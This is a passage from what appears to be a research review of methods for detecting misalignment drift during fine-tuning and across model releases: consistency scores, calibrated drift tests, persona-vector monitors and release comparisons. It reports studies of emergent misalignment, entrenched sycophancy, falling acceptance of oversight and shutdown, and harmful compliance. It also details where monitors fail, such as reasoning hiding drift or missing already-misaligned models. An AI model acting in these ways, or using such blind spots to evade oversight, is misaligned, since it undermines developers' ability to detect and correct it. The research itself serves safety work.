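Costa and Vicente tested whether text coherence and repeat consistency decline together. For each of their four models, they calculated how much more the harmful copy had lost than the benign control on each measure. The correlation between the two was −0.27. Four models are too few for this to mean much, but it provides no evidence that one measure can replace the other. GPT-4o's replies still averaged 96 for text coherence after fine-tuning on insecure code, even though its ratings in character had become much less stable. Qwen3-235B's text coherence fell further after fine-tuning on secure code (to 46) than on insecure code (to 51), so anyone relying on text coherence would have mistaken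 the benign control for the harmful copy.

### Harmful behavior that is stable

Some harmful behaviors are more stable than others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani made open models misaligned in several ways and then trained them to be more consistent. In the main experiments, this training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs but sycophancy in only 25%. One method, which makes a model's internal activity similar for related prompts, lowered emergent misalignment by an average of 17 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

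Africa and Mani suggest the difference comes from how stable each behavior is. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to cheat on a task took many forms. Pressure to be consistent may remove a behavior that varies from one attempt to the next, but it can reinforce a harmful behavior that the model repeats every time.

The explanation is incomplete, because emergent misalignment also fell slightly when models were trained on single answers of their own, with no selection for agreement. But it fits the evidence from repeated questions. A sycophantic model asked the same question ten times, with the user's opinion unchanged, may give the same flattering answer every time. The tester has to change the user's opinion and compare the answers to find the contradiction.

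### Whether inconsistency appears before the harm

All these experiments measured consistency after training had finished. They show that harmful fine-tuning can make a model inconsistent, but not that the inconsistency appears before the misalignment. Testing that would require measuring both at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. No study appears to have done this, so it is unknown how long before emergent misalignment inconsistency appears, if at all. Costa and Vicente propose such a comparison, with matched benign controls, as future work.

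Other measurements show there could be time for a warning. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training runs of about 40 steps. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned much earlier, after learning about 39% of their task.

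A decline in truthfulness wasn't a reliable warning either. In the code experiments, truthfulness declined in 13 runs and alignment in 7, but both declined in only 5.

A different signal, the gradient norm, measures how strongly the training data pushes the weights to change. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that it peaked well before behavior did. But Rao and colleagues saw no clear peak in their own training runs, apart from one they considered spurious.

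An early fall in consistency could also look like a warning of misalignment when it is an effect of fine-tuning in general. Robustness drops after benign fine-tuning too, so it might fall in the first few steps of any training run, before a harmful run produces misalignment. The relevant lead time starts only when the harmful copy becomes less consistent than a benign control at the same step.

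## Comparing versions directly with calibrated tests and internal readings

The main alternative to measuring internal consistency is to ask two versions of a model the same questions and compare their answers. This can detect a complete reversal even if neither version contradicts itself.

Versions are hard to compare because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan, who published a drift test in October 2026, handles this the way a laboratory checks a scale, by measuring the same thing twice, measuring known quantities, and stating the smallest difference the instrument can detect.

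### How Kaplan's test works

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't have a reasoning phase. The questions covered three areas:

- **Self-interest:** does the model turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require?
- **Oversight:** does it accept being stopped or modified?
- **Harmful requests:** does it refuse them?

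The self-interest and oversight areas each have 30 basic questions, or stems, with each stem phrased six ways, for 180 prompts per area. The third area has 35 questions from a standard test, without paraphrases. Another language model classified each reply as aligned or not, and hedged replies counted as not aligned. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between two versions' rates of aligned replies.

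The test compares the two versions' answers prompt by prompt, so a prompt that is hard for both doesn't look like a change. Paraphrases of one stem tend to get similar answers, so six of them provide less evidence than six unrelated questions. Kaplan therefore grouped the paraphrases of each stem together when calculating margins of error.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, called the dose, from 0% to 100%. All copies of a model had the same questions and the same amount of training. The copy trained only on correct advice was the benign control. Drift is measured against that copy rather than the original model because harmless training also changed behavior. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and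 Qwen's fell by 31 points with its reasoning off.

### Disagreement within a version as noise

Each version answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan calls the comparison of the two sets of answers the null test. Both sets come from the same model, so any difference between their aligned rates is noise. The two rates for self-interest typically differed by about 3 points. The difference exceeded its 95% margin of error in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

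The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which explains why the null test works even with a biased judge. The two samples are interchangeable, so the expected difference between them is zero whatever the judge's faults. In the same study, an unmodified model attempted 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice, and noise alone changed whether its answer was right or wrong on nine of them. A tester who compared two versions once and found nine changed outcomes would therefore have no evidence of drift.

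Repeat consistency therefore determines how precise a comparison between versions can be. Suppose two answers to the same prompt from one version disagree with probability d, on average, about whether to be aligned. If both versions have the same d and each gives m answers, then the random variation in their answers contributes

standard error of the drift = √(d/m)

The formula holds because the variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), is half the chance that two answers disagree, 2p(1 − p), and comparing two versions adds their variances. With 360 answers per version, the standard error is 1.7 points if d is 10% and 3.3 points if d is 40%.

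Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In this example, that is 4.7 points for the more consistent model and 9.3 for the less consistent one. An update that makes a model less consistent therefore also makes its other changes harder to measure.

| Model | Usual aligned rate on self-interest | Smallest detectable drift |
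|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | About 95% | 2.5–3.2 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | About 85% | 6.5–8.0 points |
| Llama | About 63% | 8.3–10.8 points |

Halving these figures would take four times as many stems. Improving the classifier would help much less, because it caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' randomness caused most of the rest.

If the test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. For example, a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9 points gives a bound of ±2.9 points. For Llama's benign control compared with the original model, the bound on self-interest was ±8.6 points, so the test could have missed a substantial change.

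Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Many published comparisons probably lack the precision to do this.

### Drift that reasoning hid

The table shows how far self-interest drifted from the benign control, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
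|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful data, the drift was 1.2 points with reasoning on, too small to detect, but 30.4 points with reasoning off, using the same weights. Reasoning was on by default, so anyone who tested only the default setting would have passed the model, and the change would have appeared as soon as an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

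In a separate experiment at the same dose, 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the drift from 21 points to 5. The model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been reasoning toward a harmful answer and then covering it up. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence.

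The gap between the two settings is also an internal inconsistency, because the same version answers the same questions differently with reasoning on and off. The benign control gave aligned answers about 97% of the time with reasoning on and 88% with it off, a gap of 9 points. For the copy trained on 75% harmful data, the rates were about 95% and 57%, a gap of 38 points. Kaplan didn't test this gap as an alarm, and the original model already had a gap of 13 points, so a small rise would mean little. But comparing the two settings requires no access to the model's internals, and here it would have revealed a change that testing only the default setting would have missed.

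A single overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run covering seven areas, the model trained only on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16. The oversight result was borderline. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that changes after fine-tuning varied widely by category and by model.

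Scoring each area separately increases the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent areas and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, at least one would give a false alarm 30% of the time. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two areas that had changed and retested them. On the new questions, the drop in self-interest was 12 points instead of 18.

All these tests can find drift only in areas that someone thought to ask about. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tries to widen the search by having a language model read paired replies from two versions and propose a difference between them. A blind test on new prompts then checks whether the difference is real.

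### How internal readings work

An internal reading is a measurement of a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as "evil". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can find a persona vector from a plain description of the trait by subtracting the average activations of one group of responses from those of a contrasting group. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen's team contrasted prompts that exhibit a trait with prompts that suppress it, and showed that the resulting vectors predict personality changes caused by fine-tuning.

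Nghiem and colleagues track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They follow these steps for each trait:

1. Write five instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it.
2. Give the original model each instruction with each of 30 questions, and record its activations just before it replies. This yields 150 recordings for each side.
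3. Average each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1.
4. During fine-tuning, run 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and measure how far its average activations have moved in that direction.

If h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, h₀ is the original model's average on the neutral prompts and h is the fine-tuned model's, then

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

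movement along the trait = (h − h₀) · d

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose h⁺ − h⁻ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average activations from (10, 5) to (9, 2), the change is (−1, −3), and the movement along d is −0.6 − 2.4 = −3, which is three units away from the trait.

Comparing a persona vector's effect with that of other directions helps check whether the vector is meaningful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) added both kinds of vector to a model's activations and measured how its behavior changed. The persona vectors changed the trait 3 to 10 times as much as random directions or vectors built from shuffled labels.

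### Detection and timing

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses the seven movements to predict what share of a model's answers are misaligned. It raises an alarm if the predicted share exceeds 6%, the level at which they also count a checkpoint as dangerous. They fitted it on four kinds of training data and tested it on three others, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The test covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

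| Basis of the alarm | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector ("evil") | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of activations, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (error on the training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. Seven unrelated directions, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

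The difference in false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where dangerous checkpoints are presumably rarer than in this test. If 5% of checkpoints were dangerous, about 72% of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be real, compared with 17% of the single persona vector's.

The monitor gave little advance warning, with a median lead time of zero. Of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavior crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterward. But all five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and it flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed safe.

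Other studies suggest that training on a small share of harmful data can change a model internally without affecting its answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into many separate features. In GPT-4o they found a "toxic persona" feature that perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This feature became substantially more active when 5% of the training data was harmful, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% harmful data for health advice and 75% for code.

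In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) used a similar tool and detected harmful medical advice when it made up 1% of the training data. Tests of the model's output revealed harm only when that share reached 7.5%. Kaplan's trait readings were less sensitive, and most had barely changed at 7.5%, but the two studies used different models and methods.

These results show high sensitivity but don't establish a lead time. A model trained on 5% harmful data may never misbehave, so an alarm at that level may not precede any harm. It would give early warning only if later updates added more harmful data. Wang and colleagues also selected their feature knowing what misbehavior to look for, and they acknowledge that unknown problems would be harder to find.

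### Why internal readings can mislead

Internal readings require access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't give to outside testers of closed models. The readings also change for harmless reasons. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, but its answers became no more self-interested. The additional shift from training on harmful advice was only about half as large. Nghiem and colleagues found that an alarm based only on movement along the main direction of drift falsely flagged about 69% of checkpoints in long, harmless training runs. An alarm that also accounted for the number of training steps flagged at most 2.8% for any of the four models.

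Measuring from the benign control solves much of this problem. Qwen's power-seeking reading then reached 20% of its full shift at a dose of 25%, 49% at 50% and 71% at 75%, which closely matched the model's behavior with reasoning off. Chance in training still adds noise, and two copies trained on the same data with different random starting points differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

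The monitor's low error rates also depend on familiar conditions. Nghiem and colleagues tried it in several others:

| Change in conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Researchers reworded the instructions used to find the directions | 8.8% |
| Training changed all the weights instead of a small added set | 21.7% |
| New model (Qwen 14B), without recalibration | 100% |
| Same new model, after recalibration | 16.4% |
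| Model already misaligned before the update | 100% |

The last result is a serious problem when a model is updated repeatedly. If one update makes the model misaligned and nobody notices, the same monitor may also miss the next version. Recalibrating did not solve this, because a setting that caught most dangerous checkpoints also flagged many safe ones.

Parekh's method needs no examples of harmful behavior, but it needs a trusted earlier version of the model. It has been tried only on models with up to 2 billion weights, and it was much less accurate on one of the four models and also when training changed only a very small set of added weights.

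A direction may measure more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors partly overlap with a model's tendency to refuse requests. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the usual procedure finds no usable direction for some traits. Rao and colleagues found that changes in the direction of the weight updates did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

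### How the methods compare with consistency scores

| | Consistency score | Comparing answers | Internal readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per version | Often thousands of answers, plus a way to match them | 790 replies in Kaplan's test, plus a classifier | 115 prompts and no replies, after an expensive setup |
| Access | Ability to ask questions | Ability to ask questions | Activations |
| Earlier version | Needed only to detect a rise | Needed, though stored answers may be enough | Needed |
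| Judging which answers are good | Not needed | Needed to tell harm from other changes | Needed for setup by Nghiem and colleagues, but not by Parekh |
| False alarms | Common after harmless fine-tuning in the tests so far | About 5% per comparison by chance, plus intended changes | 2% in familiar conditions, but can be much higher elsewhere |
| Lead time before misbehavior | Unknown | None, but may detect small changes before users notice | Usually none in the one study that timed it |

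No study appears to have tested all three methods on the same models. Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with several alternatives, but not with a consistency score. The table therefore combines results from different models, kinds of training and definitions of harm, so it can't show which method is best.

All three methods need a benign control, which means a second training run, to separate harm from the ordinary effects of training. Reusing stored answers from an earlier version saves money but adds some error. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's aligned rate varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

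Testing behavior often enough can make up for some of the missing lead time. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models every five training steps, so they could go back to the last safe checkpoint. Internal readings could reduce the number of full tests by showing which checkpoints need one.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect consistency scores and direct comparisons to disagree. If harmful training gradually lowers a model's chance of giving an aligned answer from 95% to 5% on every question, the chance that two of its answers to the same question disagree rises from 9.5% to a peak of 50% halfway through, then falls back to 9.5%. A repeat-consistency test would detect the change partway through, but by the end the model would look as consistent as it did at the start, while a direct comparison would show a 90-point drop in aligned answers.

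Kaplan's experiment could provide a first comparison on real models. Kaplan kept two replies to each prompt, used six paraphrases of each stem in two of the areas, and took internal readings of many of the same models. Anyone with those records could calculate repeat and paraphrase consistency at each dose and check whether either changed before the aligned rate did.

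## Models followed through repeated training and successive releases

Developers train a model with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference training, then usually revise it again after release. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Learning in Transition* that each round can erode what earlier rounds established. Changes could therefore add up even if each update looks harmless.

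As in the research on emergent misalignment, no study appears to have measured internal consistency often enough to show whether it changed before, alongside or after the drift. Existing studies track opinions, safety, ability or style, and only a few also record something close to internal consistency.

### When opinions move during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights and saved checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, five times each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. They used two measures:

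drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end − probability at the start

drift time = steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level / total steps

If the share of neutral answers rises from 30% to a peak of 70% after 100 of 1,000 steps and stays there, the drift magnitude is 0.40 and the drift time is 0.10.

Supervised fine-tuning changed models' opinions early, and sometimes by a lot. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became much more neutral about immigration, with a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The datasets probably explain the difference, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.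 Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions, so these changes fit the definition of drift.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training then changes opinions very little, though their figures are less clear-cut. Supportive answers about climate change rose by 0.27 with one method and 0.20 with another, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Most of the other changes they list were smaller.

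Preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets differ mainly in style, so training on them teaches a model little about which side of an issue to take. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, a preference method called DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another method, PPO, barely changed it, probably because PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point.

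The study has no consistency score because it averages the five answers to each question, which hides how much they vary. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate how often those answers agreed at each checkpoint and compare that with the drift time. But the WildChat model's opinions changed so early that few checkpoints may come before the change.

### Whether later training removes an opinion

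Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled which opinions were in the training data. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They mixed the two groups' answers in 11 proportions, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%, and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on the mixtures. They started every model with supervised fine-tuning, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both.

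agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its agreement score is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. Every model and every sequence of methods amplified the imbalance on reworded training questions. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

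Further training did not always undo a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought a Llama model back to neutral, however strong its original preference. DPO on balanced answers left the model's preference nearly unchanged. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers.

A model's training history also affected how easily interventions changed its answers. The table shows how often three interventions switched answers from Republican to Democratic in models that favored Republican answers after two rounds of training.

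| Preference after the first round | Instruction to pick the Democratic answer | Last round of training partly undone | More training on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Neutral | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Democratic | 6% | 48% | 35% |

A test of final answers alone would classify all these models as favoring Republican answers, but the interventions often had more effect on models whose preference had changed. The researchers grouped together all models with a Democratic agreement score below 0.4, so some of the difference may come from how strongly each model favored Republican answers.

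These switching rates measure resistance to pressure rather than internal consistency, and the researchers measured them only after training had finished. High rates also weren't limited to models that had drifted. Models that were neutral after both rounds switched 58% of the time when told to pick the other group's answer, more than models whose preference had reversed. Frequent switching may show that a model has no settled opinion, whether or not it ever had one.

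Preferences can also spread through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues used models with a known preference to answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, covering mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the preference in every combination tested, so a developer who only checked the training data for opinions would have missed the cause.

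### Which behaviors change most

Training can change more than a model's opinions. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used 28 existing tests to compare seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models before and after training on legal or medical data. The table shows the average change in each family after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, as a percentage of the original score.

| Behavior | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
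|---|---|---|---|
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Length and detail of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Knowledge and skills fell less, by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, and stayed stable for Qwen. But after training on legal data, one large Qwen model scored 16.4% lower on tasks in several languages, even though its knowledge and instruction-following scores rose slightly. Checking only those two scores would not have revealed the decline.

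Not every change in the table is harmful or unintended, since a law firm might want shorter replies with fewer tables.

Preference training had a smaller effect. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered scores by an average of 2.7% and supervised fine-tuning by 12.7%. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the change, at least with standard datasets.

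CapTrack comes closest of the training studies to tracking internal consistency. One of its measures tests whether a model keeps track of earlier turns in a conversation and sticks to its commitments. After supervised fine-tuning, this score fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma, and later preference training recovered part of the loss. Consistency within conversations declined in the same round of training as other behaviors, but Thede and colleagues tested the models only after each complete round, so their results don't show which declined first.

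CapTrack also measures accuracy on reworded questions, but this doesn't measure paraphrase consistency, because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Not every kind of variation increased, since supervised fine-tuning made replies more uniform in length even as it changed their content.

### Harmless tasks in different orders

Long sequences of fact edits can damage a model even when single edits work. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) looked for a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks, one after another, in all six orders. After each task, they counted how many of 240 harmful requests the model complied with. The table shows two orders for each model.

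| Model and order of tasks | Original | After first task | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: code, German summaries, science questions | 52.1% | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| Mistral: science questions, German summaries, code | 52.1% | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama: German summaries, code, science questions | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama: science questions, German summaries, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

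Both models ended up complying more often than before in all six orders. The average rose from 52% to 69% for Mistral and from 6% to 34% for Llama. Both models also got better at the tasks, so task scores did not reveal the loss.

In the second row, Mistral's compliance fell by 15 points after the last task but was still 6 points above its original level. Someone comparing it only with the previous version would have seen an improvement.

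The order of training also mattered. Llama's compliance rose to only 10% when science questions came first, but averaged 48% when they came last. The same data can therefore have different effects at different points in the sequence, so a benign control for a later update has to go through the same earlier updates.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried two ways to protect Mistral during training, and measured how closely an internal direction associated with refusal matched the original one, where 1 is a perfect match. In this experiment, the match was a poor guide to safety. Mixing in examples of refusals reduced it to 0.72 but lowered compliance with harmful requests to 1%. When the model was instead trained to keep its original output probabilities on the same examples, the match was 0.98, but compliance stayed at 47%. Mixing in refusals also made Mistral refuse many more harmless requests.

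The researchers didn't measure internal consistency, so their results don't show whether the models became erratic about refusing before they began to refuse less often.

### When popular scores improve and accuracy falls

Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, reviewed ten versions of a Qwen model from a project to teach computer science in Chinese. The engineers had relied partly on a score measuring the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers. That score rose from 0.292 for the original model to 0.506 for the version they deployed, but accuracy on 1,359 multiple-choice questions fell from 70.9% to 67.9%.

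That net loss of 40 correct answers understates the change. The new version got 135 questions wrong that the original had gotten right, and 95 right that the original had gotten wrong.

The project had also trained a version from the original model instead of from the latest one. Its accuracy was 70.8%, almost the same as the original's. But when a language model compared the two newer versions' open-ended answers, it preferred each version 61 times. The engineers considered this a tie and kept the less accurate version.

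Across the project's seven comparisons, the judge changed its choice in roughly 12% to 22% of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. This inconsistency is the judge's, and Zhang and Fan did not measure the consistency of the models it was judging.

### A monitor for self-improvement loops

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a monitor for systems that repeatedly criticize and improve their own work. Its main alarm is the Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current response with its first response to the same task. The index combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

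- **Meaning:** the distance between numerical representations of the two responses.
- **Distribution:** how far recent responses as a group have moved from the starting ones.
- **Structure:** differences in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists.
- **Vocabulary:** differences in how often each word appears.

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

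The researchers chose the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using a small set of responses that people had labeled as drifted or not. The paper gives the size of this calibration set as six tasks in one place and 18 in another.

The index measures how much the text has changed, which may have little to do with goals. Suppose a model replaces a short, wrong answer with a much longer, correct one, and the four measures are 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 0.4 in the order above. The index is then 0.52, which triggers the alarm. If a model changes "I would accept being shut down" to "I would not accept being shut down", its goal has apparently reversed, but the structure and vocabulary have hardly changed.

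Sahoo and colleagues tested the monitor with Qwen3-8B on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, with up to 20 attempts at each. Average quality scores rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming, from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, below the threshold.

These tests don't appear to have changed the model's weights. After each attempt, the system wrote a new prompt based on feedback about the last response, and the model tried again. The results therefore don't show how the index would change if the model were updated.

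The researchers also didn't check the alarms against independent evidence of changed goals. They had human labels of drift only from the calibration phase, and they report no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the main tests. In 16 tasks that never settled on a stable result, the index crossed its threshold after 4.5 attempts on average. The researchers treat this as early warning, although they didn't measure any later harm.

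The paper mentions internal consistency only as an example of a rule users could add. The researchers report no separate results for it, so the study can't show whether consistency changed before or after the index did.

### Successive releases

Studies of released models cover real updates, but outside researchers can usually only compare the models' answers to questions. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), and found large changes on several tasks.

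Their figures for how often one version's answers disagreed with each other, 2.8% and 7.0%, indicate the level of noise but not whether the models became more or less consistent between March and June.

*ChatLog* (2023) took more frequent measurements, sending the same 1,000 questions to ChatGPT three times a day under a model name that OpenAI could point to newer versions. The questions were repeated to reduce the effect of randomness. Comparing each day's three answers to the same question could also provide a daily measure of repeat consistency, which could show whether consistency changed before the answers themselves did.

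According to Kaplan, M. Z. Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models in 2026. Kaplan does not describe any measurement of internal consistency alongside those changes. Kaplan also notes that neither this study nor the other comparisons of released models report the smallest change they could detect.

*The Moving Target* compares three generations of each of four open model families on five trust-related tests. The average change between neighboring generations was well above what the researchers expected from chance. They used three prompt formats, so their data could also show whether later generations were more sensitive to wording, but their main result covers only the size of the change. A new generation may be a largely new model, so differences between generations may not come from repeated updates to one model.

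Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, provide the clearest example of a model changing while its name stayed the same. They studied how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusions, mania or belief in conspiracies. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and two research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside support.

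When the same ChatGPT-5 model name was tested two months apart through OpenAI's API, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed. The main study ran each of 14 scenarios only once for every combination of model and access method, so it doesn't measure how consistent the responses would be across repeated runs. It also doesn't show whether inconsistency rose before the reversal.

Results also depended on how researchers accessed the model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the API version as a way to evaluate the model used on the website. Someone who tested one release through the API and the next on the website could therefore mistake the effect of the access method for drift.

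Outsiders usually can't tell what caused a change like the one in ChatGPT-5, because a company can keep the same name while replacing the model, retraining it, or rewriting the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. New instructions could alter every answer without changing the weights.

Outsiders also can't tell from the answers alone whether the company wanted the change. The website version of ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behavior as ChatGPT-4o. The company might well have aimed for that, which would make the change a correction rather than drift that happened to be beneficial. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 sycophancy problem is more useful here, because the company described both what it had changed and what it had meant to achieve.
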